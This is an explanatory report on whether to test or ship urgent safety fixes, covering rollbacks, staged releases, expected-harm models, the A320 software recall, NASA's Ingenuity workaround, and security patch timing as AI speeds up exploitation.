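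A rollback can fail if the data format or the hardware has changed since the old version was released. Suppose the new version stores an end time with every road closure, a field the old version doesn't have. The old version might ignore the closures, treat them all as permanent or fail to start. If the company has since bought cars with a different camera, the old software may not be able to read it.

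Rolling back also restores the old version's faults. In the invented cycle-lane record, version 8.1 stops close enough to the kerb but turns left less safely than its successors. Rolling back may also reopen a security hole that attackers already know about. The old version's service record reflects the conditions at the time, so two good months in a dry summer are weak evidence for a fleet that has since expanded into a snowy city.

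Sanghi (2026) is a software engineer at Cyngn, which makes industrial autonomous vehicles. In *Staged rollouts become safety evidence*, he advises companies to define in advance what would trigger a rollback and how to roll back an update that has changed several control units, and then to practise doing it. He also thinks some faults are better handled by "rolling forward", or releasing a corrected version instead of restoring an old one. That makes sense if the old version can no longer run safely, but the company must then rely on another new piece of software.

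### The A320 rollback of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air. The autopilot corrected the pitch after four or five seconds, according to the French accident investigation agency BEA's notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the US investigators' preliminary report, reposted as *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

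On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Airbus traced the problem to the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps move the control surfaces on the tail and wings. Its notice to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), listed only one type of ELAC as affected, and only when running software version L104. In the worst case, the tail surfaces could move without a command and overstress the airframe. The notice told airlines to return to version L103+ before the next flight, a job of about three working hours.

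European and American regulators made this mandatory the same day with emergency directives. Airlines could fly each aircraft up to three times without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that a high-energy particle can flip a single bit in a chip, turning a 0 into a 1. Airliners generally don't use radiation-hardened chips, which are bigger and slower and need more power. Designers rely instead on several computers checking each other, and sometimes on software that keeps three copies of important values so that it can spot and repair a corrupted one. New code without this protection can therefore make a computer more vulnerable to radiation, even if the hardware is unchanged. Daniels suspects that this happened with L104 but acknowledges that he is guessing.

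The official cause is also less settled than the headlines about solar flares implied. EASA attributes the susceptibility to a software update, but its directive *AD 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, still calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", and the US investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May. Airbus could act without a full explanation because it had established that earlier software versions did not have the problem.

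The rollback was fast. Airbus said around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, out of about 11,300 in the A320 family according to CTV News. Airbus (2025) reported that by 1 December, three days after the notice, fewer than 100 still needed the work. The number that needed changing may have been well below 6,000. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft but estimated that only about 550 might need the change.

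Hardware caused most of the difficulty. Aaj TV's *Airbus narrows software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall* reports that mechanics had to carry a device called a data loader into each cockpit, and at least one major airline did not have enough loaders. Some older computers could not take new software, so mechanics had to replace them. Industry sources first put the number of aircraft with these computers at more than 1,000 and later lowered it.

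The airlines also lost safety improvements that L104 had introduced when they rolled it back. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) describes a new limit on how far pilots could raise the nose after certain failures, which delays a stall, and other protections that L104 kept working when related equipment broke down. Giving these up was probably right, because they help only after something else has failed, whereas the radiation fault could affect a healthy aircraft in normal flight.

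Rolling back further could have been dangerous. In 2022, regulators had required airlines to replace certain older ELACs because of a different fault. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2022) warned that the fault could make the flight path unstable after take-off. An instruction to install "the previous software" would therefore not have been safe, so Airbus had to name the exact version. The 737 MAX, by contrast, had no earlier version to return to, because MCAS had been part of the aircraft from the start.

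### How much a small stage can catch

A company that has to send out a new version can still limit how many people a regression endangers by releasing the version in stages. The number of miles driven in a stage determines which faults it can reveal. If a regression causes one detectable event every M miles on average, the chance that none occurs in a stage of m miles is e^(−m/M), by the formula behind the zero-failure rule.

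Suppose the invented fleet, whose cars each drive 100 miles a day, receives an update with two regressions. One makes a car brake hard for no reason every 4,000 miles. The other causes a severe collision every 2 million miles.

| Stage | Miles | Chance of missing the braking fault | Chance of missing the collision fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cars for 3 days | 12,000 | 5% | 99.4% |
| 400 cars for 3 days | 120,000 | Almost none | 94% |
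| 2,000 cars for 3 days | 600,000 | Almost none | 74% |
| All three stages | 732,000 | Almost none | 69% |

The braking fault will very probably appear in the first 40 cars. The collision fault will probably go undetected through all three stages, and the full fleet would then have a severe collision about every five days. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one such collision in the first stage, the 40 cars would have to drive a total of 6 million miles, which would take about four years.

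Tracking near misses can improve these odds. If the collision fault also causes 200 near misses for every collision, the cars will have a near miss every 10,000 miles, and the chance of missing the fault in the first stage drops from 99.4% to 30%. This works only if the company knows which near misses to look for. If poor reporting means the company notices only a quarter of the needless braking, the chance of missing the braking fault in that stage rises from 5% to 47%.

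Staging reduces harm even when it fails to reveal a fault in the update. Over the nine days, the expected number of severe collisions would be 1.8 with a full release and about 0.4 with a staged one. However, cars waiting for the update still have the fault it was meant to fix. For the stop-sign fault, which injures someone about once in 100 million miles, the delay adds about 0.03 expected injuries.

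### Deciding when to stop

Sanghi recommends *health gates*, which are limits on measurements that a release has to stay within for a set time before it goes to more vehicles. The measurements cover both the installation, such as how many vehicles completed it, and how the vehicle runs afterward, such as how often its computer restarts. He warns particularly about updates that give correct answers slightly too slowly. On some vehicles, a perception program that used to finish early may occasionally miss its deadlines, and across a large fleet these failures can look random.

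The limits are hard to choose because the old version has problems too. The table above assumes that it never brakes without cause. Suppose it does so once every 4,000 miles, and the update doubles the rate. The first stage would average six cases instead of three. If the company pauses at seven, a harmless update will cause a false alarm about 3% of the time, but the regression will trigger the pause only 39% of the time. In the second stage, which would average 60 cases with the regression and 30 without it, a limit of 41 would catch the regression more than 99% of the time, with a similar false alarm rate.

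The company can therefore set a low threshold for pausing in the first stage, when a false alarm delays only a small release. It should also compare the new version with the old one on the same days and in the same districts, since rain may make both brake more. These limits are invented examples for the first 12,000 miles of the stop-sign fix.

| What happens | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A car hits a person or drives past a hand-held stop sign | One case | Return all 40 cars to the old version and keep them away from roadworks |
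| A car brakes hard for no reason | Five cases | Pause and study the recordings |
| The software runs too slowly | More than 5% of its cycles exceed the time allowed | Pause |
| The computer restarts | More often than with the old version | Pause |
| A car installs only part of the update | One case | Keep that car parked |

The first limit needs no statistics, because one serious event is reason enough to stop. But staying within it would prove very little about the fix. The fleet meets a worker with a hand-held sign only once in 100,000 miles, so there is an 89% chance that the 40 cars would never meet one. To learn whether the fix works on the road, the company would have to send the cars to roadworks deliberately, preferably with trained operators on board.

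Someone also needs the authority to act on the limits. Sanghi notes that if a company has not decided beforehand who can halt a release, people will decide during an incident. A manager who can raise the limit from five to eight on the day can avoid it entirely.

### Is the first stage an experiment on the public?

The objection that pedestrians never agreed to the risk also applies to a staged release. A hospital would need consent to try a new drug on 40 patients, and a company that updates 40 cars first must also have some doubt about the software, or it would update the whole fleet at once.

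Defenders of staging can reply that a full release would be worse. At the cautious rate calculated for the bus fix, about six injuries per 10 million miles, the first stage has roughly a 1 in 140 chance of injuring someone. A full release would cause an expected 0.7 injuries over the same three days. Staging protects nearly everyone, including most of the people who live where the first cars drive.

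This is a good argument against releasing to everyone at once, but it doesn't justify skipping tests. If the company could have found a fault on a track or in a simulator, it has no good reason to look for it on streets with pedestrians. The objection is therefore much stronger when the first stage replaces deferred tests than when it follows them. An urgent fix usually falls between these two cases. Putting trained operators in the first 40 cars would answer much of the objection, since they can take over when the software makes a mistake, though not always in time.

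A company will be tempted to start every release in the same convenient district, and the people there would then bear the early risk each time. Rotating the districts would be fairer, but engineers would lose some of the benefit of comparing releases on familiar roads.

### Mixed versions and parked cars

During a staged release, the fleet runs at least two software versions, and people have to know which car has which. Remote staff may need to handle the same situation differently depending on the version. The company also has to keep the interim restriction on every car that still has the fault. If it reopens roads with roadworks to the whole fleet when only half the cars have the fix, the other half will start misreading signs again.

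This kind of confusion occurred during the A320 rollback. A Finnair flight left almost an hour late while the pilots checked which software version the aircraft had, according to a passenger quoted in The Star's *Airbus issues major A320 recall, threatening global flight disruption* (2025). Being certain of the version is worth an hour's delay. A robotaxi can make the same check in a moment and should do so before every trip.

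A company can easily forget cars that are switched off or out of contact when it sends out an update. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 robotaxis are in repair shops when the company installs the stop-sign fix, and they return to service with the old software. Over a year, they would cause an expected 0.07 injuries, more than half of the 0.12 that the entire fleet would have caused during the 30-day wait. The company might meanwhile have recorded the fault as fixed.

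Sanghi therefore wants companies to record which vehicles were eligible for an update, which ones installed it and what happened afterwards. A central list can be wrong, so it is safer if a car with an outdated version also cannot start a trip. Similarly, EASA's directive barred an affected aircraft from carrying passengers until mechanics had changed its software. The directive also banned airlines from putting L104 back on an aircraft after the change, because a mechanic replacing a broken computer months later could otherwise have installed a spare with the same fault.

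## Choosing between shipping now and testing longer

Each extra day of testing gives engineers another chance to find a regression but also leaves people exposed to the old fault for another day. Researchers have studied this trade-off for decades, usually in terms of money. For example, *A cost-benefit stopping criterion for statistical testing* proposes balancing the cost of more testing against the expected cost of failures in the field, which depends on how many units are in use and how heavily people use them. Delaying an urgent fix can injure people, however, so the model below counts injuries from both the old fault and any regressions in the fix.

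### A simple model

expected harm = h·t + p(t)·H·f·D + h·(1 − f)·D

The first term is the harm the old fault does during testing. The second is the harm from a regression that testing missed. The third is the harm the old fault does in cars still waiting for the fix while the company tries it on others, and it is zero if every car gets the fix at once. All the numbers here are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
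|---|---|---|
| h | Injuries per day from the known fault | 0.02, or one every 50 days |
| t | Days of further testing | The company chooses |
| p(t) | Chance that a serious regression survives the testing | 0.15·e^(−t/5), which is 15% now and 10% after two days |
| H | Injuries per day the regression would add if every car had it | 0.5, or one every two days |
| D | Days until the company withdraws a bad update, and the length of the first stage | 2 |
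| f | Share of the fleet updated first | The company chooses |

A real company would estimate h from its driving records and p from its history of failed fixes. With the invented values, the formula gives these results.

| Plan | Days of testing | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Update every car immediately | 0 | 0.15 |
| Update every car at the best time | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| Update every car after a longer test | 10 | 0.22 |
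| Update 10% of cars first, immediately | 0 | 0.05 |
| Restrict the fleet, then update every car at the best time | 13.5 | 0.04 |
| Restrict the fleet, then update 10% first at the best time | 2.0 | 0.02 |

If every car gets the fix at once, the company should test for about two days. Each day of delay adds 0.020 expected injuries from the old fault. The first day of testing lowers the expected injuries from a regression by 0.027, and the second by 0.022, but the third would lower them by only 0.018. Testing for two days reduces the total only from 0.15 to 0.14, so the company has little to gain from deliberating over one more day.

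Updating 10% of the cars first makes a much bigger difference. A regression would then reach a tenth as many cars, which cuts its expected harm from 0.15 to 0.015. The other cars keep the old fault for two more days, adding 0.036. Another day of testing would prevent less than 0.003 of expected harm but add 0.020 from the old fault, so the company should start the first stage immediately.

The restriction in the table cuts the old fault's harm by 90%, to 0.002 injuries a day. Because each day of delay then does less harm, testing is worth continuing for 13.5 days before a full release. Combining the restriction with a small first stage gives the lowest total harm, and the best testing time falls back to two days.

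### How a small first stage can make things worse

In the model, the company always withdraws a bad update after two days, however few cars have it. If this were literally true, expected harm would be lowest with no cars in the first stage, but the company could not detect a bad update that no car was running.

Suppose the company learns of a regression only when it injures someone. If every car is updated, the first injury happens after two days on average, which matches the value of D. If a tenth of the cars are updated, it happens after 20 days on average. With a first stage that long, the formula gives 0.51 expected injuries, mostly from the old fault in cars that haven't been updated yet. That is more than three times the harm from updating every car after two days of testing. With these numbers, a full release becomes the better choice once the first stage has to last longer than about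 five and a half days.

Ending the first stage after two days regardless doesn't solve the problem. Even if the fix contains the regression, there is a 90% chance that nobody in that stage will have been injured by then, in which case the company will send the fix to every car. Expected harm is about 0.19. For it to fall below 0.14, the two-day stage needs at least a 40% chance of exposing the regression. Tracking near misses helps raise that chance.

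In an example of the confidence calculation from Bishop and colleagues, accident-free operation justified about five times as much further operation. Two days with a tenth of the fleet equals a fifth of a day with all of it, so by that ratio an accident-free first stage would justify only one day with the full fleet, or two days with half of it. If the two days with half the fleet also passed without an accident, the company could justify six days with every car, but a single accident would undo all of this confidence.

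Koopman objects to relying on accident-free operation in this way. *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the summary of one of his talks, argues that the phased deployments companies use to justify updates expose road users to undue risk, and suggests building confidence from the safety case instead. His objection is convincing when a company treats an accident-free first stage as proof that the fix is safe, but less convincing when the company already has good evidence and uses the first stage to limit the damage if that evidence is wrong.

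### Uncertain inputs and failed fixes

Companies rarely know p, and they know even less about how fast testing reduces it. The table shows how the best time for a full release changes when one assumption changes.

| Changed assumption | Best testing time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 days |
| The chance of a regression starts at 10% | None |
| The chance of a regression starts at 30% | 5.5 days |
| Tests expose regressions half as fast | None |
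| Tests expose regressions twice as fast | 2.7 days |
| The company takes 10 days to withdraw a bad update | 10.1 days |
| The fix has only a 50% chance of working | 5.5 days |

The result for slower tests is uncomfortable because a company could use its own poor testing as a reason to release sooner. Older release models have a similar problem. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) describes one in which very high testing or delay costs make it best not to test at all. In the same model, if repairs after release cost far more than the system is worth, the best choice is not to use the system. For a robotaxi company, that would mean parking the cars, an option it should consider whenever the model recommends releasing untested software.

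A wrong guess about p may add less harm than the table suggests. Suppose the chance of a regression starts at 30%, but the company assumes 15% and updates every car after two days. The expected number of injuries is then 0.24, compared with 0.21 at the best release time. Underestimating H can add much more harm. If the regression would injure five people a day instead of one every two days, releasing after two days gives 1.04 expected injuries, while waiting 13.5 days gives 0.37. Engineers should therefore put more effort into estimating the worst a regression could do than into refining its probability.

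The basic formula also assumes that the fix works. If the fix has only a 50% chance of working, releasing it a day earlier prevents half as much harm on average, and more testing becomes worthwhile. If the company has also lifted its restriction and the fix fails, harm from the old fault rises from 0.002 back to 0.02 injuries a day until someone notices.

Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, modelled repairs that can fail repeatedly. If each failure gives engineers a one in ten chance of finding and correctly repairing the fault, fixing it will take ten failures on average. In his hypothetical avionics example, one failure in 1,000 causes an accident, so the expected number of accidents over the fleet's life is at most 0.010, provided the aircraft stay on the ground during each repair attempt.

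If the aircraft keep flying during repairs, the limit rises with the delay:

| Repair delay | Expected accidents, at most |
|---|---|
| None | 0.010 |
| 1 month | 0.013 |
| 2 months | 0.017 |
| 3 months | 0.021 |

A three-month delay only about doubles the risk because failures in this example are rare. By Bishop's formulas, the growing fleet takes almost seven months to accumulate ten failures. Doubling the chance of a successful repair would reduce the three-month figure to 0.013, the same reduction as cutting the delay to one month. The obstacle to successful repair is mostly diagnosis, so Bishop suggests that recording more flight data might be a cost-effective way to reduce accidents. Robotaxis already record a lot of data, but a company that doesn't understand its fault may still gain more from a week of investigation than from releasing its best guess at a fix.

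Bishop's model assumes that repairs add no new faults, so it leaves out the main reason for caution with an urgent fix. He acknowledges that early users could face a higher risk than later ones, and that regulators did not accept this kind of argument.

Restricting the fleet can also cause injuries, because vehicles take detours and some riders switch to human drivers. In the invented example, if this added just 0.001 injuries a day, restricting the fleet and testing at length before a full release would be no better than immediately updating 10% of an unrestricted fleet. At 0.018 added injuries a day, the restriction would cause as much harm as it prevented.

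Finally, the formula adds up injuries regardless of who suffers them, which is unacceptable under the consent argument. Running the calculation separately for each group would at least show whether a choice reduces injuries in one group by increasing them in another.

### The Ingenuity helicopter

NASA had to choose between a workaround and new software in April 2021, when a fault stopped its Ingenuity helicopter from flying on Mars. On 9 April, a full-speed test of the rotors ended early. NASA's *Mars Helicopter Flight Delayed to No Earlier than April 14* (2021) explains that a "watchdog" timer, which stops the sequence if something goes wrong, had expired as the flight computer tried to switch from pre-flight to flight mode. The helicopter was unharmed.

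The team first favoured modifying and reinstalling the flight control software, which NASA's *Work Progresses Toward Ingenuity’s First Flight on Mars* (2021) described as "the most robust path forward". Engineers began an independent review and tests on Earth. Meanwhile, they tried adding a few commands to the flight sequence to change its timing slightly. This allowed the helicopter to complete a full-speed spin on 16 April.

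NASA's *Working the Challenge* (2021) compared two options, new software and extra commands. The new software was a straightforward fix, but it would take several more days to transfer and load and would change code that had been stable for nearly two years. The extra commands left that code unchanged, and engineers had tested them extensively on Earth and Mars.

The team chose the commands even though it expected them to work only about 85% of the time. NASA's *Why We Choose to Try Our First Helicopter Flight on Monday* (2021) gave two further reasons: a failed attempt would leave the helicopter safe, and the team could try again on the following days. Engineers sent the new software to Perseverance as a backup but did not install it on the helicopter.

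The arithmetic supports this decision. If each attempt has an 85% chance of success and each failure delays the flight by a day, the average delay is about 0.18 days per flight, or less than one day over five flights. SpaceNews reported that NASA hoped to make up to five flights in a 31-day campaign. Installing the new software first would have used several of those days before the helicopter had flown.

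The commands worked for the first three flights and failed on 29 April. NASA (2021) said the failure was in line with the expected 15% chance per attempt. The helicopter flew the next day and stayed up for 117 seconds, according to SpaceNews. Four attempts are too few to confirm the 15% failure rate, but at that rate the chance of at least one failure was 48%, so the result is not surprising.

A failed attempt had only minor consequences because the timer stopped the helicopter while it was still on the ground. The team learned of the failure the same day and could send the commands again, and nobody was nearby to be hurt. In the model, H was close to zero and D was about a day. A bad software installation could have had far worse consequences, because nobody could go to Mars to repair the helicopter.

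*Flight 8 Success, Software Updates, and Next Steps* (2021) reports that NASA's team replaced the workaround with a permanent fix in June, after the helicopter had made seven flights with the old software. The team tested the rotors at a slow 50 revolutions per minute on 18 June, and the next flight confirmed that the update had worked. The team also stopped taking colour images on two flights because it suspected that the cameras had overloaded the computer and made an earlier flight unstable. Giving up these images let the flights continue while the team prepared a separate update.

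The reliability a workaround needs depends on what happens when it fails. A robotaxi company could accept an 85% success rate if a failure kept the car in its depot, but not if it meant the car didn't stop at a road worker's sign. A failure that leaves the car safely stopped but blocking a busy street falls in between.

### Expected harm or a fixed minimum

The model is an expected-harm rule, under which the company chooses the plan expected to injure the fewest people. The main alternative is a fixed minimum, which forbids releasing any version that has not passed a set list of tests, regardless of the expected harm.

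The best argument for the expected-harm rule is that an injury from the old fault is as bad as one from a new fault. A ten-day minimum would raise the invented company's expected injuries from 0.14 to 0.22. If the old fault were ten times as harmful, the expected number would be about 2.0 with a ten-day wait and 0.15 with an immediate full release. Kalra and Groves used similar reasoning against delaying self-driving cars, and RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* estimates that avoiding the delay could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

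Testing can also continue after release. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), a paper on rewards for finding security flaws, cites Jiang and colleagues (2012), who showed that with continued testing, an earlier release can lead to fewer failures over a product's life, even if it contains more bugs at the start.

Defenders of a fixed minimum of testing can reply that a company whose cars are that dangerous should park them while it finishes the tests. The delay then mainly means lost fares and inconvenience. This reply is strong for robotaxis, which one operator can stop within hours, but weaker for a system that people cannot safely do without, such as an implanted medical device.

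The main reason for a company to set a fixed minimum testing time months in advance is that it is much harder to argue away than a calculation made during an emergency. In an emergency, the inputs are guesses, often made by people who want the fix released. If a manager who wants to ship tonight assumes a 10% chance of a regression instead of 15%, the calculated best testing time falls from two days to none. The FAA's estimate for the 737 MAX depended just as heavily on one guess about pilots.

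Another argument concerns responsibility. Koopman (2024) defines acceptable safety as meeting every safety constraint, so an acceptable net risk alone is not enough. In slides for a separate talk, Koopman (2024) says that statistics do not excuse negligence, since "'Safe' drivers don't get free passes to run red lights". By the same reasoning, a company that skips a basic test and injures someone should not be excused just because it expected the early release to save lives on average.

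A short minimum testing period adds little expected harm. In the invented example, delaying the fix for 12 hours of testing leads to an expected 0.01 injuries from the old fault. Before a full release, the tests are worth running if they catch at least one in 15 regressions. Before a 10% release, they would have to catch two in three, assuming the first stage works as well as it does in the model. If that stage could easily miss the regression, the tests would be worth running even if they caught far fewer.

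The two rules can be combined. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes applying fixed tests first and weighing risks only if the system passes them. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) similarly minimises expected cost while requiring a set level of reliability at release.

For an urgent fix, combining the two rules makes more sense than using either alone. The company would first run a short list of tests chosen for the type of change, then use the expected-harm calculation to decide how much longer to test and how many cars to update. If the fix failed these minimum tests, the company would keep the fleet restricted or parked while engineers corrected it. The minimum tests have to be much shorter than full re-validation, or they would rule out urgent fixes.

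## Security patches and attackers

The calculations so far treat a fault's danger as fairly steady. If the robotaxis misread one stop sign in ten this week, they will probably do the same next week. This assumption fails for a *vulnerability*, a flaw that someone can deliberately use to make a system misbehave. Its danger depends on what attackers know and want, which can change overnight.

Suppose the invented fleet of 4,000 robotaxis obeys emergency-stop commands from remote staff, and a programming error lets outsiders forge them. The cars have driven 24 million miles and nobody has forged a command yet. This record offers very little reassurance, though under the zero-failure rule it would be fairly reassuring for an ordinary fault. The rule assumes the same chance of failure in every mile, but the chance of a forged command is close to zero until somebody works out how to send one.

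Under ISO/SAE 21434, the main security standard for road vehicles, engineers rate how feasible an attack is instead of how often one has happened. They can consider the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge an attacker would need, and how easy it would be to get access. The rating can go out of date in a day if someone publishes a tool that lets a novice carry out in minutes an attack that took experts months.

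A misread sign endangers people near one car, but one forged command could stop all 4,000 cars in the fleet in the same minute. If one sudden stop in 200 injures somebody, such an attack would cause 20 injuries. At a 1% chance of an attack in the next 30 days, the expected harm is 0.2 injuries, compared with 0.12 for the stop-sign fault. Managers who leave the flaw open for that month will see no attack 99 times out of 100, which makes the patch easy to put off.

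Publishing a patch can increase the risk of attack for anyone who hasn't installed it, because attackers compare the new software with the old to find the flaw. A robotaxi operator has some protection because it doesn't release its driving software to the public. But its cars probably contain widely used components, such as the Linux operating system, and a supplier's patch for one of those reveals the flaw to everyone.

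A staged release of a security patch to 40 cars may reveal a regression, but it won't show that the patch stops attacks, because probably nobody will attack those cars.

Rolling back a security patch reopens the vulnerability it fixed. Attackers sometimes force a device back to an old version for this reason, so designers often block devices from installing older software. If the patch then makes an operator's cars brake for no reason, the operator can't return to the previous version. It can prepare for this by building a second version that combines the previous driving code with the security patch, though this version needs its own tests.

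### The argument for waiting

People who run ordinary computers have long had a good reason not to install patches immediately, which is that some patches are bad. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, turned this into a model. As the days pass, other users install the patch and report problems, so the chance that it has an undiscovered defect falls. Meanwhile more attackers learn to use the flaw, so the chance of a break-in rises. The model recommends installing the patch as soon as:

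chance of a bad patch × cost of recovering from it + cost of installing ≤ chance of a break-in × cost of recovering from it

If installing costs almost nothing, only the ratio of the two recovery costs matters. If a patch has an 18% chance of being bad and a break-in would cost five times as much as a bad patch, it is time to install when the chance of a break-in reaches 3.6%. If a break-in could crash cars and would be 50 times as bad as a bad patch, that threshold drops to 0.36%.

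The paper puts the lowest total risk at the point where the two risks are equal, which isn't quite right. As with testing time, total risk is lowest when waiting another day adds as much risk as it removes, which can happen before or after the two risks are equal. The point where they are equal is still a usable rule of thumb.

The paper's 18% figure comes from its own data on 136 publicly listed vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2001. Beattie and colleagues could assess a patch for 112 of them, and vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches. Half of the bad patches were discovered within about 17 days, though one took 500. Of the 19 replacement patches, 3 were also faulty.

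From these data they suggested installing patches after either 10 or 30 days, when the discovery of bad patches slowed noticeably. But they had no good figures for the chance of a break-in, which varies greatly from site to site. The two dates are therefore based only on when defects had usually surfaced in patches from around 2000, and don't show how long a site could safely remain vulnerable.

The benefit of waiting also depends on other people installing the patch first. Beattie and colleagues joke in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. A robotaxi company patching its own software is in roughly that position, because nobody else is running the patch. It would learn nothing by waiting ten days, and only its own testing can lower the risk. Waiting makes more sense for a patch to a shared component that thousands of other companies are already installing.

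The model also leaves out the option of switching off the vulnerable service, on the grounds that a site that can do without a service probably shouldn't be running it. For a robotaxi company, switching off the service is often the best temporary measure. The company could disable remote stop commands for a week, for example, provided its staff had another way to stop a car. A later economic model by Ioannidis, Pym and Williams treats patching as a trade-off between confidentiality and availability. A vehicle operator would also have to consider physical safety, which could easily outweigh both.

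### How quickly attackers now act

The 2002 model assumes that the risk of attack starts low and rises after the patch comes out. This is largely no longer true for the vulnerabilities that attackers use. According to Google's figures in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, attacks began an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018, one day before it in 2024, and an estimated seven days before it in 2025. When attacks begin before the patch, the optimal delay may be no longer than the time needed to run a basic set of tests.

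AI probably explains little of that fall, most of which had happened by 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and systemic failures, and does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. Attacks were increasing anyway. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly published high-severity flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

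The evidence about AI is stronger for 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and that attackers exploited 141 of the year's new vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

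An AI research agent found one of these flaws by itself, in remote-access software from BeyondTrust. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were using it by the end of the week. A customer who followed the old ten-day advice would have been exposed to all six. AI sped up the discovery in this case, but not necessarily the attacks, since the attackers may have written their exploits by hand.

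In September, Google's researchers said only that attackers might be finding it easier to have AI compare patched and unpatched versions of software than to look for new flaws. By November they had firmer evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving to autonomous systems of several AI agents, and *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that one such system made this comparison with no human involved. Companies can no longer count on attackers needing weeks to analyze a patch.

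These averages cover only the small minority of flaws that somebody exploited. According to Greig, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) counted more than 67,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026 by late September. The 141 that Google counted as exploited are equivalent to fewer than one in 400 of these, though some attacks surely went unnoticed. Most security patches can therefore wait for a routine release. It is hard to identify the few that can't, but they should include any fix for a flaw that lets strangers send commands to a moving car, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

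### The outages of November 2026

Installing patches faster has its own risks, and a run of technology failures in November 2026 drew attention to them. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the main ones.

| Date in November | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Microsoft 365, including Outlook and Teams | Partly a failed server upgrade; Microsoft later found a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer |
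| 13 | The FAA's network, grounding flights nationwide for over four hours | A malfunction |
| 16 | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affecting internal hardware |
| 17 | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Disputed |

Nobody has produced evidence that these failures had a single cause. The US government and the companies said that nothing linked the failures or pointed to a cyberattack, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. Attackers did break into an unclassified CIA system, according to an anonymous source, but that was a separate incident.

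Only the NSA's failure has an on-the-record link to urgent patching. In October, AI had helped researchers find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including at the NSA, did "not come back up" as expected after the resulting patches. The agency said only that the network went down during "scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts could be true, because administrators often install urgent patches during scheduled maintenance. But Clayton was one official speaking on the day, and no published investigation has confirmed his explanation.

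Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, cites a second-hand report that this explanation also applies to banks, but JPMorgan's public statement mentioned only a bug. Microsoft's case does not fit the idea of a hasty security fix well, because the faulty change had been going out for months and the company did not say what the change was for.

Former security officials told DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime if people are careless. This worry is reasonable even if most of the recent outages turn out to be unrelated. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI was not yet as good at writing patches as at exploiting flaws. If he is right, defenders will have more patches to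 test and less time for each one.

### Rules that set deadlines

Regulators have handled this trade-off quite differently. The table compares US rules for medical devices and government computers with UN rules for cars.

| Rule | Time allowed | Testing | Temporary protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B of the Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act | A regular cycle for most unacceptable flaws; "as soon as possible" for critical ones | The maker needs processes that give reasonable assurance of security | Not specified |
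| FDA guidance on devices in use (2016) | 60 days to fix an uncontrolled risk | The maker validates the fix within the 60 days | Expected within 30 days |
| CISA's directive for federal agencies (2026) | Three days for the worst flaws | Has to fit within the deadline | The agency may disable the system or take it offline |
| UN Regulation 155 | A "reasonable" time | The maker tests its security measures before approval | Mitigation counts as a response |

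Congress added section 524B in December 2022. It requires makers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to plan for vulnerabilities before the devices go on sale. A critical flaw that could cause uncontrolled risks calls for an urgent, *out-of-cycle* patch, but the law doesn't specify a number of days.

Under the FDA's older guidance, a medical device maker that learns of an uncontrolled risk should tell its customers, offer interim protections and plan a repair within 30 days. It should validate the repair and send it out within 60 days of learning of the risk. A maker that does this, belongs to an information-sharing group and knows of no deaths or serious injuries from the flaw can avoid the usual report to the agency. The FDA also doesn't normally need to review a change made solely to improve security. Sixty days is long compared with how quickly attackers move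 in 2026, but many patients can't just switch a device off, so a bad patch could be as dangerous as an attack.

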